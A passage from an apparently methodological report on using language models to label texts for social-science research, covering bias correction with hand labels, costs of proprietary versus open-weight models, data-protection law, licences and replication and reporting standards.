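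Wang and Li tested this on three real datasets: news sentences classified by whether they express opinion, online comments by whether they are hate speech, and protest events by type. They applied the same correction to labels from two proprietary models and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and compared the resulting regression coefficients with those from a fully hand-labelled corpus. The table gives the typical error of the coefficients in percentage points.

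| Dataset and hand labels | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B | Hand labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, 500 judgements | 10.73 | 10.42 | 11.30 | 12.35 |
| Online comments, 300 labels | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, 450 labels | 4.12 | 4.09 | 4.30 | 5.19 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the right value 93 to 95 percent of the time with all three models, so validity did not differ noticeably between them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the most precise estimates on every dataset. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of hand labels, so a researcher using Qwen would need about 18 percent more hand labels to match Claude's precision on the news sentences, and about 5 percent more on the comments.

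These results use a refinement in Egami and colleagues' method. The software estimates from the hand labels how often each model label is right, and uses that probability as *Ŷ* instead of the model's raw 0 or 1. It makes each text's prediction using only other texts' hand labels, a step called cross-fitting.

In the first validation example in this report, 67 percent of the sentences that the model labelled right-wing were truly right-wing, as were 7 percent of the others. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 0.67 and 0.07 cuts the average squared error from 0.15 to 0.113. Wang and Li went further and gave the software the language model's stated probabilities for each category. This saved another 6 to 12 percent of the hand labels on the news and protest data at small labelling budgets.

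### Missed effects

The strongest objection to correcting estimates is that it often hides real effects. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, corrections missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing hand labels and model labels did. But the mixture gave false positives for 30 to 38 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that concentrates hand labels on texts the model seems likely to get wrong, reduced this rate to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 hand labels.

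Baumann and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable trade-off, and the two-party example shows why. With 250 hand labels per party, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the uncorrected one. After correction, a real 5-point difference would reach significance only about a third of the time. The uncorrected analysis looked much more precise only because it treated all 10,000 imperfect labels as correct.

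Baumann and colleagues also found that researchers often did better without the model. Using only 100 hand labels gave a false positive rate of about 10 percent. With 1,000 hand labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20 percent, and on average no method that included a language model did better. The table of standard errors above shows when to expect this. If the raw label goes into the formula, a model with an error rate above Var(*Y*) adds more noise than it removes. That limit is 21 percent when 30 percent of texts have the label, and only 9 percent when 10 percent do. In many of the study's tests, the model's error rate was probably above this limit.

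Wang and Li's results fit that explanation. When they put the models' output directly into the formula, hand labels alone beat GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen on the online comments. With the learned version, all nine combinations of model and dataset beat hand labels alone.

They also found that correcting can increase the average error. On the comments and protest events, the uncorrected probabilities gave coefficients closer to the truth in five of six combinations, because the models happened to have little bias there. A researcher can't count on this, because checking it would require the full set of hand labels. The uncorrected estimate may be a reasonable risk for a forecast or a first look at the data, but it has no valid confidence interval.

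A researcher who does use a model can choose it by comparing candidates on her hand-labelled sample. Baumann and colleagues found that picking the best performer this way cut the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was the best choice only 49 percent of the time.

### Reversed signs and an ensemble of open models

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a case in which every prompted model got the direction of an effect wrong. They used the tweets by members of the US Congress from the comparison with RoBERTa described earlier, and regressed whether a tweet was uncivil on the member's party, chamber and gender. With hand labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats'. With labels from ten combinations of model and prompt, it was positive every time and statistically significant in eight. The models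 included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 series and the open-weight Gemma, Llama and Mistral, so checking the finding with several of these models would not have revealed the error.

RoBERTa's labels reproduced the hand-label result without any correction, but it had trained on hand labels for about nine-tenths of the same tweets.

Model choice mattered less in the other two datasets. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimated how political threats in news articles changed over time, GPT-5.5 with examples came very close to the hand-label result. Llama and Mistral overstated the trend, and GPT-5.5 mini understated it. In the data on negative political advertisements, the best open and proprietary models gave similar answers. These patterns were not predictable from F1 scores alone.

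Design-based supervised learning corrected the estimates in all three datasets. Even when GPT-5.5 mini labelled the tweets without examples and got 48 percent wrong, the corrected estimate was within about 0.02 of the hand-label coefficient. But when Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled 10 percent of the tweets, the confidence interval was 0.46 wide with that model and 0.30 with the best one, compared with 0.25 for the same hand labels without a model.

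To narrow the intervals, they combined Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They fitted a logistic regression on hand-labelled tweets to weight each model's label, and used the probability it predicted for each tweet as *Ŷ* in the correction. The combination was 23 percent more precise than the best single model, and researchers don't have to guess which model is best. A team can also archive all three models, which it couldn't do with the GPT-5.5 series. But the interval was about the same as with hand labels alone.

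I suspect part of the gain comes from turning labels into probabilities rather than from combining models. The single models' raw labels appear to have gone straight into the formula, which does badly when a model makes many errors. Running one model's labels through the same logistic regression would show how much the other two contribute.

A researcher can estimate the benefit of a model before labelling her corpus. Suppose the political scientist drew her 200 validation sentences at random from the 100,000, so that they can also serve as her correction sample. The variance of the hand labels is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the average squared error of the learned prediction is 0.113. When a corpus is this large, dividing the variance by the squared error gives the factor by which the model increases the effective number of hand labels, here about 1.66. The corrected analysis is therefore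 as precise as one based on about 330 hand labels, so the 100,000 model labels add as much precision as 130 more hand-labelled sentences would. A better proprietary model with a squared error of 0.10 would raise the effective number by only about 40 more.

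## Money, hardware and confidential data

Once a researcher corrects her estimates with hand labels, a small gap in accuracy between two models matters little, so she can reasonably choose between them on price and privacy. Open-weight models are cheaper than the best proprietary models, but usually not cheaper than the cheapest proprietary ones. They protect data better only if the text stays on a machine that the researcher or her institution controls. These advantages are more limited than many people expect. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues, for instance, list cost and data protection among ChatGPT's major drawbacks.

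### The price of a label from an API

Companies charge by the token and charge more for output than for input. For *N* texts, the bill is

$$C_{\text{API}} = N \times \frac{T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

*T* is the number of tokens per text and *p* is the price per million tokens. The input includes the codebook, which the researcher normally resends with every text. Fang and colleagues estimate that 100 words make 120 to 150 tokens and recommend a small pilot run to measure the total. A pilot is especially useful with reasoning models, because providers charge for the reasoning as output even when the label is a single word.

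Hilbig reports that, at the list prices of May 2026, the 16,425 labels for his 34 tasks cost about $71 with GPT-5.5 (0.43 cents each) and about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano (0.024 cents each). At those rates, labeling a million texts would cost roughly $4,300 with GPT-5.5 or $240 with nano, and the political scientist's 100,000 sentences would cost about $430 or $24.

Other projects fall between these two figures. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) reports a cost of about $104 for 143,933 GPT-5 classifications of sentences containing the verb "consider". In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for hate speech for $28, while crowd workers labelled 5,000 for $416. That is 0.11 cents per comment for the model and 8.3 cents for the crowd workers.

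### Running a model on a laptop

On her own hardware, the researcher pays a fixed cost to get started and then a small amount per text:

$$C_{\text{own}} = S + N \times t \times r \qquad\qquad N^{*} = \frac{S}{c_{\text{API}} - c_{\text{own}}}$$

*S* is the set-up cost, meaning the extra labour and any equipment she buys. *t* is the time per text in hours, *r* is the hourly running cost, and *c* is the cost per text once everything is working. *N*\* is the break-even number of texts, above which her own hardware is cheaper.

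Hilbig's running times on a 32 GB MacBook give the hours.

| Model | Minutes per 500 texts | Hours for 100,000 | Hours for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 5 | 17 | 167 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7 | 23 | 233 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29 | 97 | 967 |

Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the three, would need 40 days of continuous running to label a million texts. Qwen3 30B-A3B is the fastest because it uses only about three billion of its weights for each call.

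Electricity hardly matters. If the laptop draws 60 watts and power costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, Gemma 4 26B uses about $2 of electricity per million texts. The break-even point therefore depends almost entirely on *S*. Suppose that the political scientist already owns a suitable laptop and spends ten more hours setting up the local model than she would setting up an API, and that her time costs $40 an hour. Then *S* is $400, and

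$$N^{*}_{\text{GPT-5.5}} = \frac{400}{0.00432 - 0.000002} \approx 93{,}000 \qquad N^{*}_{\text{nano}} = \frac{400}{0.000244 - 0.000002} \approx 1{,}700{,}000$$

For her 100,000 sentences, using the laptop would cost about $30 less than GPT-5.5 and about $375 more than GPT-5.4 nano. If she had to buy a laptop for $2,500, the break-even point against GPT-5.5 would rise to about 670,000 texts. She would avoid most of the set-up cost on her next project.

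The laptop can be as fast as an API. Hilbig's hosted models took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per text, and Gemma 4 26B took 0.84. The "consider" project needed 58.6 hours, or about 1.5 seconds per classification. But an API user can send many requests at once, and a laptop can do little else while it labels texts.

### Prices at the end of 2026

The next table shows the cost of annotating 100,000 sentences at 600 input tokens and 10 output tokens each, with no reasoning. The rates come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an earlier OpenAI price list that includes GPT-6 Luna. The rates for companies that host Gemma come from CloudPrice, a comparison site.

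| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 100,000 sentences | With batch discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $520 | $260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $260 | $130 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $130 | $65 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6.50 | $3.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B, outside hosts | $0.09–0.38 / $0.34–1.15 | $6–24 | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for customers who submit requests in a large file and wait for the results, usually up to a day. OpenAI also offers 30 percent off for completion within two hours and 40 percent off within eight hours. This suits annotation well because nobody is waiting for an individual label. Hilbig sent 7,605 requests to GPT-5.5 this way for an estimated $14.13 and got a usable answer to every one.

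Reasoning can easily cost more than everything else. If a model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per sentence, the full-price bill would rise by $800 for GPT-6.2 Astra and by $10 for GPT-6 Luna.

Long codebooks also raise the bill, but providers discount text that repeats across requests. Sending a 5,000-token codebook with each of 100,000 sentences uses 500 million input tokens, which would cost $2,000 with Claude Opus 5.5 at the normal rate. Anthropic charges a twentieth of that rate when its servers can reuse the stored text, which cuts the codebook's cost to about $100.

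Renting a GPU replaces the laptop's electricity with an hourly fee. At an assumed $2 an hour, the GPU would have to label 17 sentences a second to match GPT-6 Luna's discounted price. Software that processes many sentences together might reach that speed. Sending one sentence at a time is the simplest way to get repeatable labels, but at half a second per sentence, the job would take 14 hours and cost $28.

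A poor set-up can make annotation far more expensive. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) tested several models on scoring 64 transcripts. Qwen 14B on a rented GPU took about 38 hours and cost ¥50.61, while DeepSeek-R1 through an API took 30 minutes, cost ¥0.66 and was considerably more accurate. Both models are open-weight, so openness can't explain the 77-fold difference in cost. The rented GPU was probably running very inefficiently, since it took about 36 minutes per transcript.

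### Putting many texts in one prompt

Putting several texts in each prompt can cut the bill more than any discount would, because the researcher sends the codebook less often. If the codebook takes 570 tokens and each sentence takes 30, a prompt with one sentence uses 600 input tokens. With 25 sentences per prompt, each sentence uses 570/25 + 30, or about 53 input tokens.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether putting many texts in one prompt makes the labels less accurate. They ran eight hosted models on 3,962 expert-coded tweets about content moderation, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. At 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the cost fell by about 84 percent. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did much worse, losing 27 to 36 points at 250 or more tweets per prompt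 and often returning output that a script couldn't read.

Pipal and colleagues also had models label several variables at once, such as a tweet's topic and stance. With up to ten variables, every model except GPT-5 nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy on one variable at a time. With 25, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.1 points for most models and by 15.5 for GPT-5 nano. Padding a four-variable prompt to the same length did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from the extra variables rather than the longer prompt. Labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables would take 4,000 requests instead of 400,000, cutting the cost for a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

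These tweets were short and in English. Hilbig tried ten texts per prompt on all 34 of his tasks and got more uneven results. The laptop models ran 1.23 to 1.86 times faster, and their average F1 barely changed. But Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72 percent of Mexican freedom-of-information requests when it had to give each one seven labels. GPT-5.5 failed on 68 percent of news stories about US protests with ten stories per prompt, and on 40 percent with twenty. Failure doesn't rise steadily with the number of texts, so a researcher has to test the exact combination of model, codebook and prompt size she plans to use.

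Even when accuracy is stable, the other texts in a prompt may influence each label. Pipal and colleagues found that some models classified topics better with more tweets per prompt, perhaps because the other tweets helped them distinguish between categories. If the political scientist filled each prompt with sentences from a single party, a model might label a fairly right-wing sentence neutral because the sentences around it were also Conservative, which would shrink β. She should mix the parties at random and save the groupings, since rerunning the study with different groupings may produce different labels.

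### Models too large for a laptop

The laptop calculation applies only to models that fit in the laptop's memory, and the largest open-weight models need far more. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates the memory and hardware costs for three of these models, with weights stored at 8 bits.

| Model | Memory | GPUs | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
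| Qwen3-235B | 235 GB | 4 | $60,000 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 GB | 6 | $90,000 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,000 GB | 16 | $240,000 |

A researcher would have to label about 23 million sentences to recover $60,000 if her alternative were GPT-6.2 Astra at the discounted price, or 1.8 billion if it were GPT-6 Luna. Buying this hardware for one annotation project makes no sense. Most people who use the largest open models rent GPUs, pay an outside host or use a university cluster. Cluster time may be free to the researcher, but the university still pays for it.

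A model's size does not reliably predict its energy use. McLaren and colleagues measured electricity use while labelling political texts and found that DeepSeek R1 used about twenty times as much as Llama 3.1, although both have 70 billion weights. DeepSeek R1 wrote much longer answers, even when prompted for only a label. The 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 used less energy than the smallest versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

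Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, sorted public comments on Germany's search for a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. Simple classifiers trained on 189 labelled comments were at least as accurate as the prompted language models and used a small fraction of the energy. They also found that energy use rises almost in proportion to running time, so a researcher who can't measure electricity can compare models by how long they take on the same machine.

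### When open-weight models are cheaper

The table compares total costs for the same 600-token requests, assuming the batch discount for the proprietary models, prices of $0.13 and $0.38 per million tokens for hosted Gemma, and the $400 set-up cost for the laptop.

| Sentences | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B, outside host | Gemma 4 26B, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $26 | $0.33 | $0.82 | $400, 2 hours |
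| 100,000 | $260 | $3.25 | $8 | $400, 23 hours |
| 1,000,000 | $2,600 | $33 | $82 | $402, 10 days |
| 10,000,000 | $26,000 | $325 | $818 | $421, 97 days |

Hosted Gemma is cheaper than the proprietary flagship at every size, and the laptop is cheaper than the flagship above about 150,000 sentences. The laptop is cheaper than GPT-6 Luna only above 13 million sentences, which would take it four months to process. Hosted Gemma costs more than Luna at every size in the table, although a few hosts roughly match Luna's undiscounted price.

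People who say open models are cheaper are usually comparing a free download with a company's best model, and in that comparison they are right. Open models aren't cheaper than the small proprietary models that companies now sell for work like annotation, although published annotation tests don't yet cover the newest of these.

For most studies, these differences are small compared with the cost of people's time. In the previous section's example, about 33 extra hand labels made up for the accuracy gap between the best laptop model and the best proprietary one. Even at a dollar each, those labels would cost much less than the $250 price difference between Astra and hosted Gemma for 100,000 sentences, if that difference hasn't changed.

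### Who pays for a replication

Anyone who reruns a study on a proprietary model pays the full cost again, possibly at an outdated price. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, almost four times the price of Claude Opus 5.5. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* shows GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 in October 2026, when the newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10. Repeating an old study exactly can therefore cost more than doing a new one, and it becomes impossible once the provider retires the model.

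Replicating a study that used an open-weight model small enough for a laptop mainly takes time, and much less of it if the original researcher archived her software as well as the weights. If she used a model that needs sixteen GPUs, the replicator can download it but may not have the hardware to run it.

Checking whether results are robust to the choice of prompt multiplies the cost and computing time. Running 20 alternative prompts over all 100,000 sentences would cost about $8,600 with GPT-5.5 at Hilbig's rate, or take 19 days with Gemma 4 26B on a laptop. Testing the prompts on a random 5,000 sentences instead would cost about $430 with GPT-5.5.

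### What leaves the researcher's machine

British manifestos are public, so the political scientist can send them to any company. If her next project used interviews with party members, each API request would give the company the full text of a passage, the account that sent it and the time. Removing names helps, but a speaker who mentions her village, her job and the year she stood for the council is easy to identify. Short texts carry this risk too. Von der Heyde and colleagues warn that people sometimes include details such as addresses in their answers to open survey questions, which is partly why they ran Llama and Mistral on their own machines.

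Providers' data policies vary by product. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that by default they didn't train models on data sent through their APIs. OpenAI kept that data for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Consumer chat products had looser rules, and OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. These policies change often, so researchers should save the terms that applied on the day they sent their data.

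A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended that September, but a researcher who had told participants that the company would delete their data after 30 days would have been wrong.

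### Health records, interviews and the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data and data that reveal political opinions, such as patient notes and interviews with party members. A researcher who sends such data to a company needs a legal basis for using them and a contract that allows the company to use them only as she instructs. If the data leave the European Economic Area, she also needs a recognised safeguard for the transfer. The GDPR usually still applies if she replaces names with codes, as long as someone holds the key.

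HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to sign an agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. Without one, the hospital must remove identifying details to the legal standard before sharing the records. Metronome, a billing-software company, lists such an agreement and a zero-retention policy among the features OpenAI sells to businesses.

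Ethics boards usually ask whether the processing matches what participants agreed to. If the consent form promised that only the research team would see the transcripts, sending them to a company breaks that promise, whatever the contract says about retention. Researchers planning new interviews can name the outside service in the consent form, but those with old transcripts may have to ask participants for consent again or keep the work in-house.

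These rules restrict the use of proprietary models but don't forbid it. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran GPT-4o as a private instance on Microsoft's European servers. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists options for processing within the EU, within the US or in a single region. OpenAI charges 10 percent more for regional processing with its recent models. Anthropic adds the same surcharge to keep processing in the United States, which doesn't help researchers whose data must stay in Europe. Even with regional processing, the company still receives the text.

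### Open weights on someone else's computer

A researcher who uses an open-weight model through an outside host gives up this privacy advantage. The host receives the same text OpenAI would have received, and it may be a small company with less experience in data-protection contracts. A routing service adds at least one more company, and if it chooses the host, the researcher may not know which company received her interviews.

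Intermediaries keep records. Li and colleagues studied hosting companies using sampled request logs from a routing service, which included token counts, timings and, for some requests, the type of task. They withheld the raw logs because these contained sensitive information about customers. They also found that routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with going directly to the model's developer. A researcher who uses routing to save money gives up privacy and, as described earlier, repeatable labels.

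Instead of using a laptop or a public host, a researcher can rent a GPU or, at some universities, use open models through the university's own API. On a rented GPU, she controls the software and can keep it from logging her texts, but she still needs a contract with the cloud company. The University of Florida's *Gemma 4 31b* page lists prices of $0.12 and $0.36 per million tokens, about the same as commercial hosts, and has a section on which classes of data users may send. Researchers should still ask where the model runs, because a university service may pass requests on to a cloud company.

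A program on a researcher's laptop can still send text elsewhere. Ollama, for example, runs downloaded models on the laptop, but since 2025 it has also offered some models that run on the company's servers. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet during a test run is a simple way to check.

Open weights can also make research on confidential data easier to replicate. Many archives let outsiders analyse sensitive data only in a secure room or on a server with no internet connection, where they can't call an API. If the archive stores the model with the data, a replicator can regenerate the labels there. Any adapter trained on the data should stay there too, because a fine-tuned model can memorise passages from its training texts and output them for anyone who downloads it.

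### Licences

A researcher who downloads a model's weights may not be free to use or share them however she wants. Licence terms vary between models and even between versions of the same model. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, according to Plushcap's *Gemma 4 Pricing, Benchmarks & Real-World Cost Analysis*. This licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, provided they keep the licence and notices with it. The political scientist could therefore deposit a copy with her labels. Earlier Gemma versions, including the Gemma 3 models in several of the studies above, came with Google's own terms, which ban certain uses and require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions.

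Meta's Llama licence allows redistribution with conditions, such as including the licence and displaying the words "Built with Llama". Meta did not license the 11- and 90-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models, which also process images, to people and companies based in the European Union. Von der Heyde and colleagues, who work in Germany, therefore could not use them. An EU team trying to replicate an American study that used one of those models would have the same problem, even though the weights can be downloaded.

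Some developers permit only non-commercial use of their models. Mistral released Mistral Large 2 under such a research licence, which suits most university work but can be a problem if a company funds or co-authors the study.

Licences can also apply to the labels. Since version 3.1, Meta has let people use Llama's output to train other models, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". A political scientist who labelled 5,000 sentences with Llama 3.1, trained an encoder on them and published the model would have to follow that rule, even if the encoder originally came from Google.

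## Reporting rules and replication standards

Researchers disagree about whether to avoid proprietary models, use them only with a stated reason, or test them like any other annotator. Hardly any journals or conferences have a rule on this. For annotation, the records a researcher keeps matter about as much as the choice of model, because others can use them to check much of a study without running the original model.

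### When researchers accept proprietary models

In *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science* (2023), the political scientist Arthur Spirling made an early case for open models. He asked how another group could repeat a study when the training data might have changed and the company might no longer support the model. He also worried that the undisclosed training texts might include private messages, or writing by children too young to consent. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he wanted researchers to build open models together. The company Hugging Face built BLOOM this way, with over 1,000 volunteer researchers.

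Open weights keep a model available but don't resolve concerns about consent. A researcher would need a fully open model, such as OLMo, to resolve them.

In 2023, Anna Rogers and colleagues made a narrower argument about research on language models themselves, that nobody can meaningfully study a closed model. Rogers also proposed that a model must be open and reasonably reproducible before anyone can require it as a baseline, the standard model that new methods have to beat. Willison quotes this rule in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. The rule limits what reviewers can demand, but a political scientist could still label her texts with GPT-4.

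In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) place the burden of justification on the user. Despite its title, *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) discusses both the merits and the limits of these models for social science.

Some psychologists go further. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, advises researchers to insist on open-source models with transparent documentation. Crockett argues that companies adjust proprietary models to suit corporate goals, which makes the output unstable, and that researchers cannot build a reproducible social science on tools whose owners have such different aims. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want psychologists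 to standardise what they report and to prioritise open models, a softer demand than Crockett's because it leaves room for exceptions.

Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers should use an open-weight model if they can. Those who can't should work out how the closed model threatens their conclusions and document what they did about it, and reviewers may reject a paper that skips this step. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research on the products themselves, such as how people respond to ChatGPT, but not for better reported scores or greater convenience.

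Hilbig recommends choosing between open-weight and proprietary models by testing both on the researcher's own hand labels. A researcher who distrusts published scores can still do this, because she measures the accuracy herself. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open-weight models, with the latest proprietary model as an optional comparison if the budget allows. They also complain that critics hold language models to a standard that older methods rarely meet, and cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found errors in at least 3.3 percent of the labels on average.

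In *Purity Tests for Academic Research Are Dirty*, Williams objects to colleagues who think everyone should use language models and to those who think nobody should. He would judge the finished research instead. He is writing mainly about AI agents that write code and organise files. His principle is harder to apply to annotation, because a reader can't judge 100,000 labels by looking at them the way they can judge analysis code by running it.

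For annotation, asking for a stated reason seems the most workable of these positions, because the researcher can often quantify the reason. In the earlier example, about 94 extra hand labels made up for the open model's higher error rate. If a hand label costs a dollar, choosing the proprietary model saves her about $94, but nobody will be able to regenerate her labels after the model is retired. That is a poor trade-off for a yes-or-no question, but it could be a good one for a long codebook on which the open models do much worse.

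### Three kinds of replication

Someone who wants to check the manifesto study may be after any of three things, and each needs different materials.

| The replicator wants to | What he needs | After the provider retires the model |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the regression | The saved labels, the party of each sentence, the hand labels and the analysis code | Still possible |
| Regenerate the labels | The sentences, the exact prompt and the same model, plus the same engine and type of GPU if he wants identical output | Impossible, unless the model was open-weight and someone kept a copy |
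| See whether another model gives the same finding | The sentences, the codebook, the hand labels and any capable model | Still possible |

Re-running the regression is the easiest check. Social Science Space's *International Debate* repeats a complaint that this kind of replication "sets a far weaker standard than reproducibility of the data". The complaint is fair, since a rerun would expose a mistake in the party variable but not a mislabelled sentence. If the researcher also deposits her hand labels, the replicator can repeat the correction and compare the model's errors for the two parties, which makes the check much stronger.

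Regenerating the labels confirms that the reported model and prompt produced them. It would reveal whether the model version changed partway through the job or someone edited the labels afterwards. It does not show whether the labels are correct.

If a replicator uses another model and gets a different β, the hand labels can help him decide which result to trust. If he gets the same β, the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because language models make many of the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that, among tweets by members of Congress that at least one of two prompted models had mislabelled, both had mislabelled 52 percent on average across pairs of models. If the errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 13 percent. For news articles about political threats, the corresponding figures were 63 and 12 percent.

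The prompted models shared fewer errors with RoBERTa, the encoder trained on hand labels (24 percent for the tweets and 27 percent for the articles), than with each other. A trained encoder is therefore a better check on a prompted model than another prompted model is. On the tweets, ten combinations of model and prompt gave the party effect the same wrong sign.

### How close a rerun has to come

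Labels regenerated through an API will rarely match the originals exactly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose a probabilistic standard. The original researcher runs the task several times with the same model and prompt, and reports the average F1 and its spread. A replication succeeds if its result falls within a preset margin of the reported average, for instance two standard deviations. They would set similar margins for the number of labels that change between runs and for the coefficients in the downstream analysis.

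For example, their three runs of Gemma 4 on political advertisements have an average F1 score of 0.5132 and a standard deviation of about 0.0011, so a replicator would need a score between 0.511 and 0.515. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 23 percent of faithful reruns would fall outside a margin based on three runs, compared with about 9 percent for a margin based on ten.

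The two-standard-deviation rule also favours unstable models. A local model that gives identical output every time has a standard deviation of zero, so the replicator would have to match its score exactly, and a change of GPU could make him fail. If a model's labels vary a lot, the margin is wide and the replicator would pass easily. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera offer two standard deviations only as an example. The political scientist could avoid the problem with a fixed margin, declaring beforehand that a replication succeeds if β comes within 0.05 of hers, whichever model she uses.

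Whatever margin she sets, a consistently wrong model can stay within it. In the invented example where the model mislabelled more Conservative sentences, β came out at 0.23 although the true value was zero. Suppose ten runs give an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The margin then runs from 0.19 to 0.27, and a replicator who gets 0.22 has reproduced a false finding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera acknowledge this, writing that "Stability, however, is not accuracy", and would still correct the estimates with hand labels.

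After that correction, a margin based on reruns is too narrow for a replication that draws a new hand-labelled sample. In the same example, the corrected gap between the parties had a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points with 250 hand labels per party. Two teams that each drew their own sample would typically get gaps that differ by three or four points, even if neither made a mistake. The margin for such a replication should come from the standard errors of the two corrected estimates.

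### Committing to a model and prompt in advance

None of these checks shows how many prompts the researcher tried before she got a result she liked. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think it is unrealistic to ask researchers to report every attempt. They suggest reporting how the researcher arrived at the final prompt, what she changed, and how the changes affected the output. They concede that this doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a prompt because of the result it gives.

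Registering the plan before labelling the corpus is a stronger safeguard. The political scientist would post a dated document that lists the candidate models, the starting prompt, the hand labels for adjusting the prompt, and a separate set for measuring accuracy. It would also include her rule for choosing a model and the regression she will run. If she plans to combine several models by vote, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would also have her fix the voting and tie-breaking rules in advance.

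Registration depends partly on trust, because the researcher could label the whole corpus cheaply and look at β before writing the plan. A co-author can reduce the temptation by keeping the party of each sentence in a separate file until the researcher has fixed the prompt, since she needs that file to calculate β. The researcher can also register several prompts and report β for all of them, which leaves her less room to choose a prompt for its result.

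A plan that relies on a snapshot of a proprietary model should also name a backup, in case the provider retires the model before the project is finished. With open weights, a researcher can register the exact file.

### What journals and conferences require

Political Analysis (2025), a political methodology journal, accepts a paper only after its replication team has reproduced the results. Authors deposit data, code and a description of the software versions, hardware and running time. The journal's guidelines contain no rule specific to language models, so an editor must decide which existing rule applies. Authors who use human coders must deposit the coders' instructions and original responses, which for a model would mean the prompt and the raw outputs. Authors who use costly proprietary software must notify the editor. When a full run needs heavy computing, the journal recommends supplying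 intermediate data that the team can start from, so a study that used a proprietary model to label its data could probably pass replication with the saved labels.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines, much as Rogers proposed. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies, includes items on the model version, any fine-tuning and human oversight. It also covers clinical matters such as the patient population, so it is better suited to labelling patient notes than manifestos.

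Social scientists now have their own checklist, GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Eighty experts voted on 22 candidate items. The 14 items that received more than two-thirds of the votes became the minimum standard, and the other eight became optional. The table gives some of the votes.

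| Item | Votes to include | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and date of access | 100% | Included |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Included |
| Settings such as temperature, and number of runs | 93.8% | Included |
| Human validation of the output | 85% | Included |
| Code for the model calls | 85% | Included |
| Conversation transcripts | 66.2% | Optional |
| Justification for the choice of model | 53.8% | Optional |
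| Comparison with other models or methods | 48.8% | Optional |
| Reasons for the design of the prompt | 36.2% | Optional |

Spirling helped to draft the checklist, but the explicit justification he had called for two years earlier fell well short of the threshold in the experts' vote. The experts may still have thought it important, since several told the organisers that they had favoured items that apply to almost any study. Feuerriegel and colleagues say that the checklist isn't meant to prescribe a choice of model.

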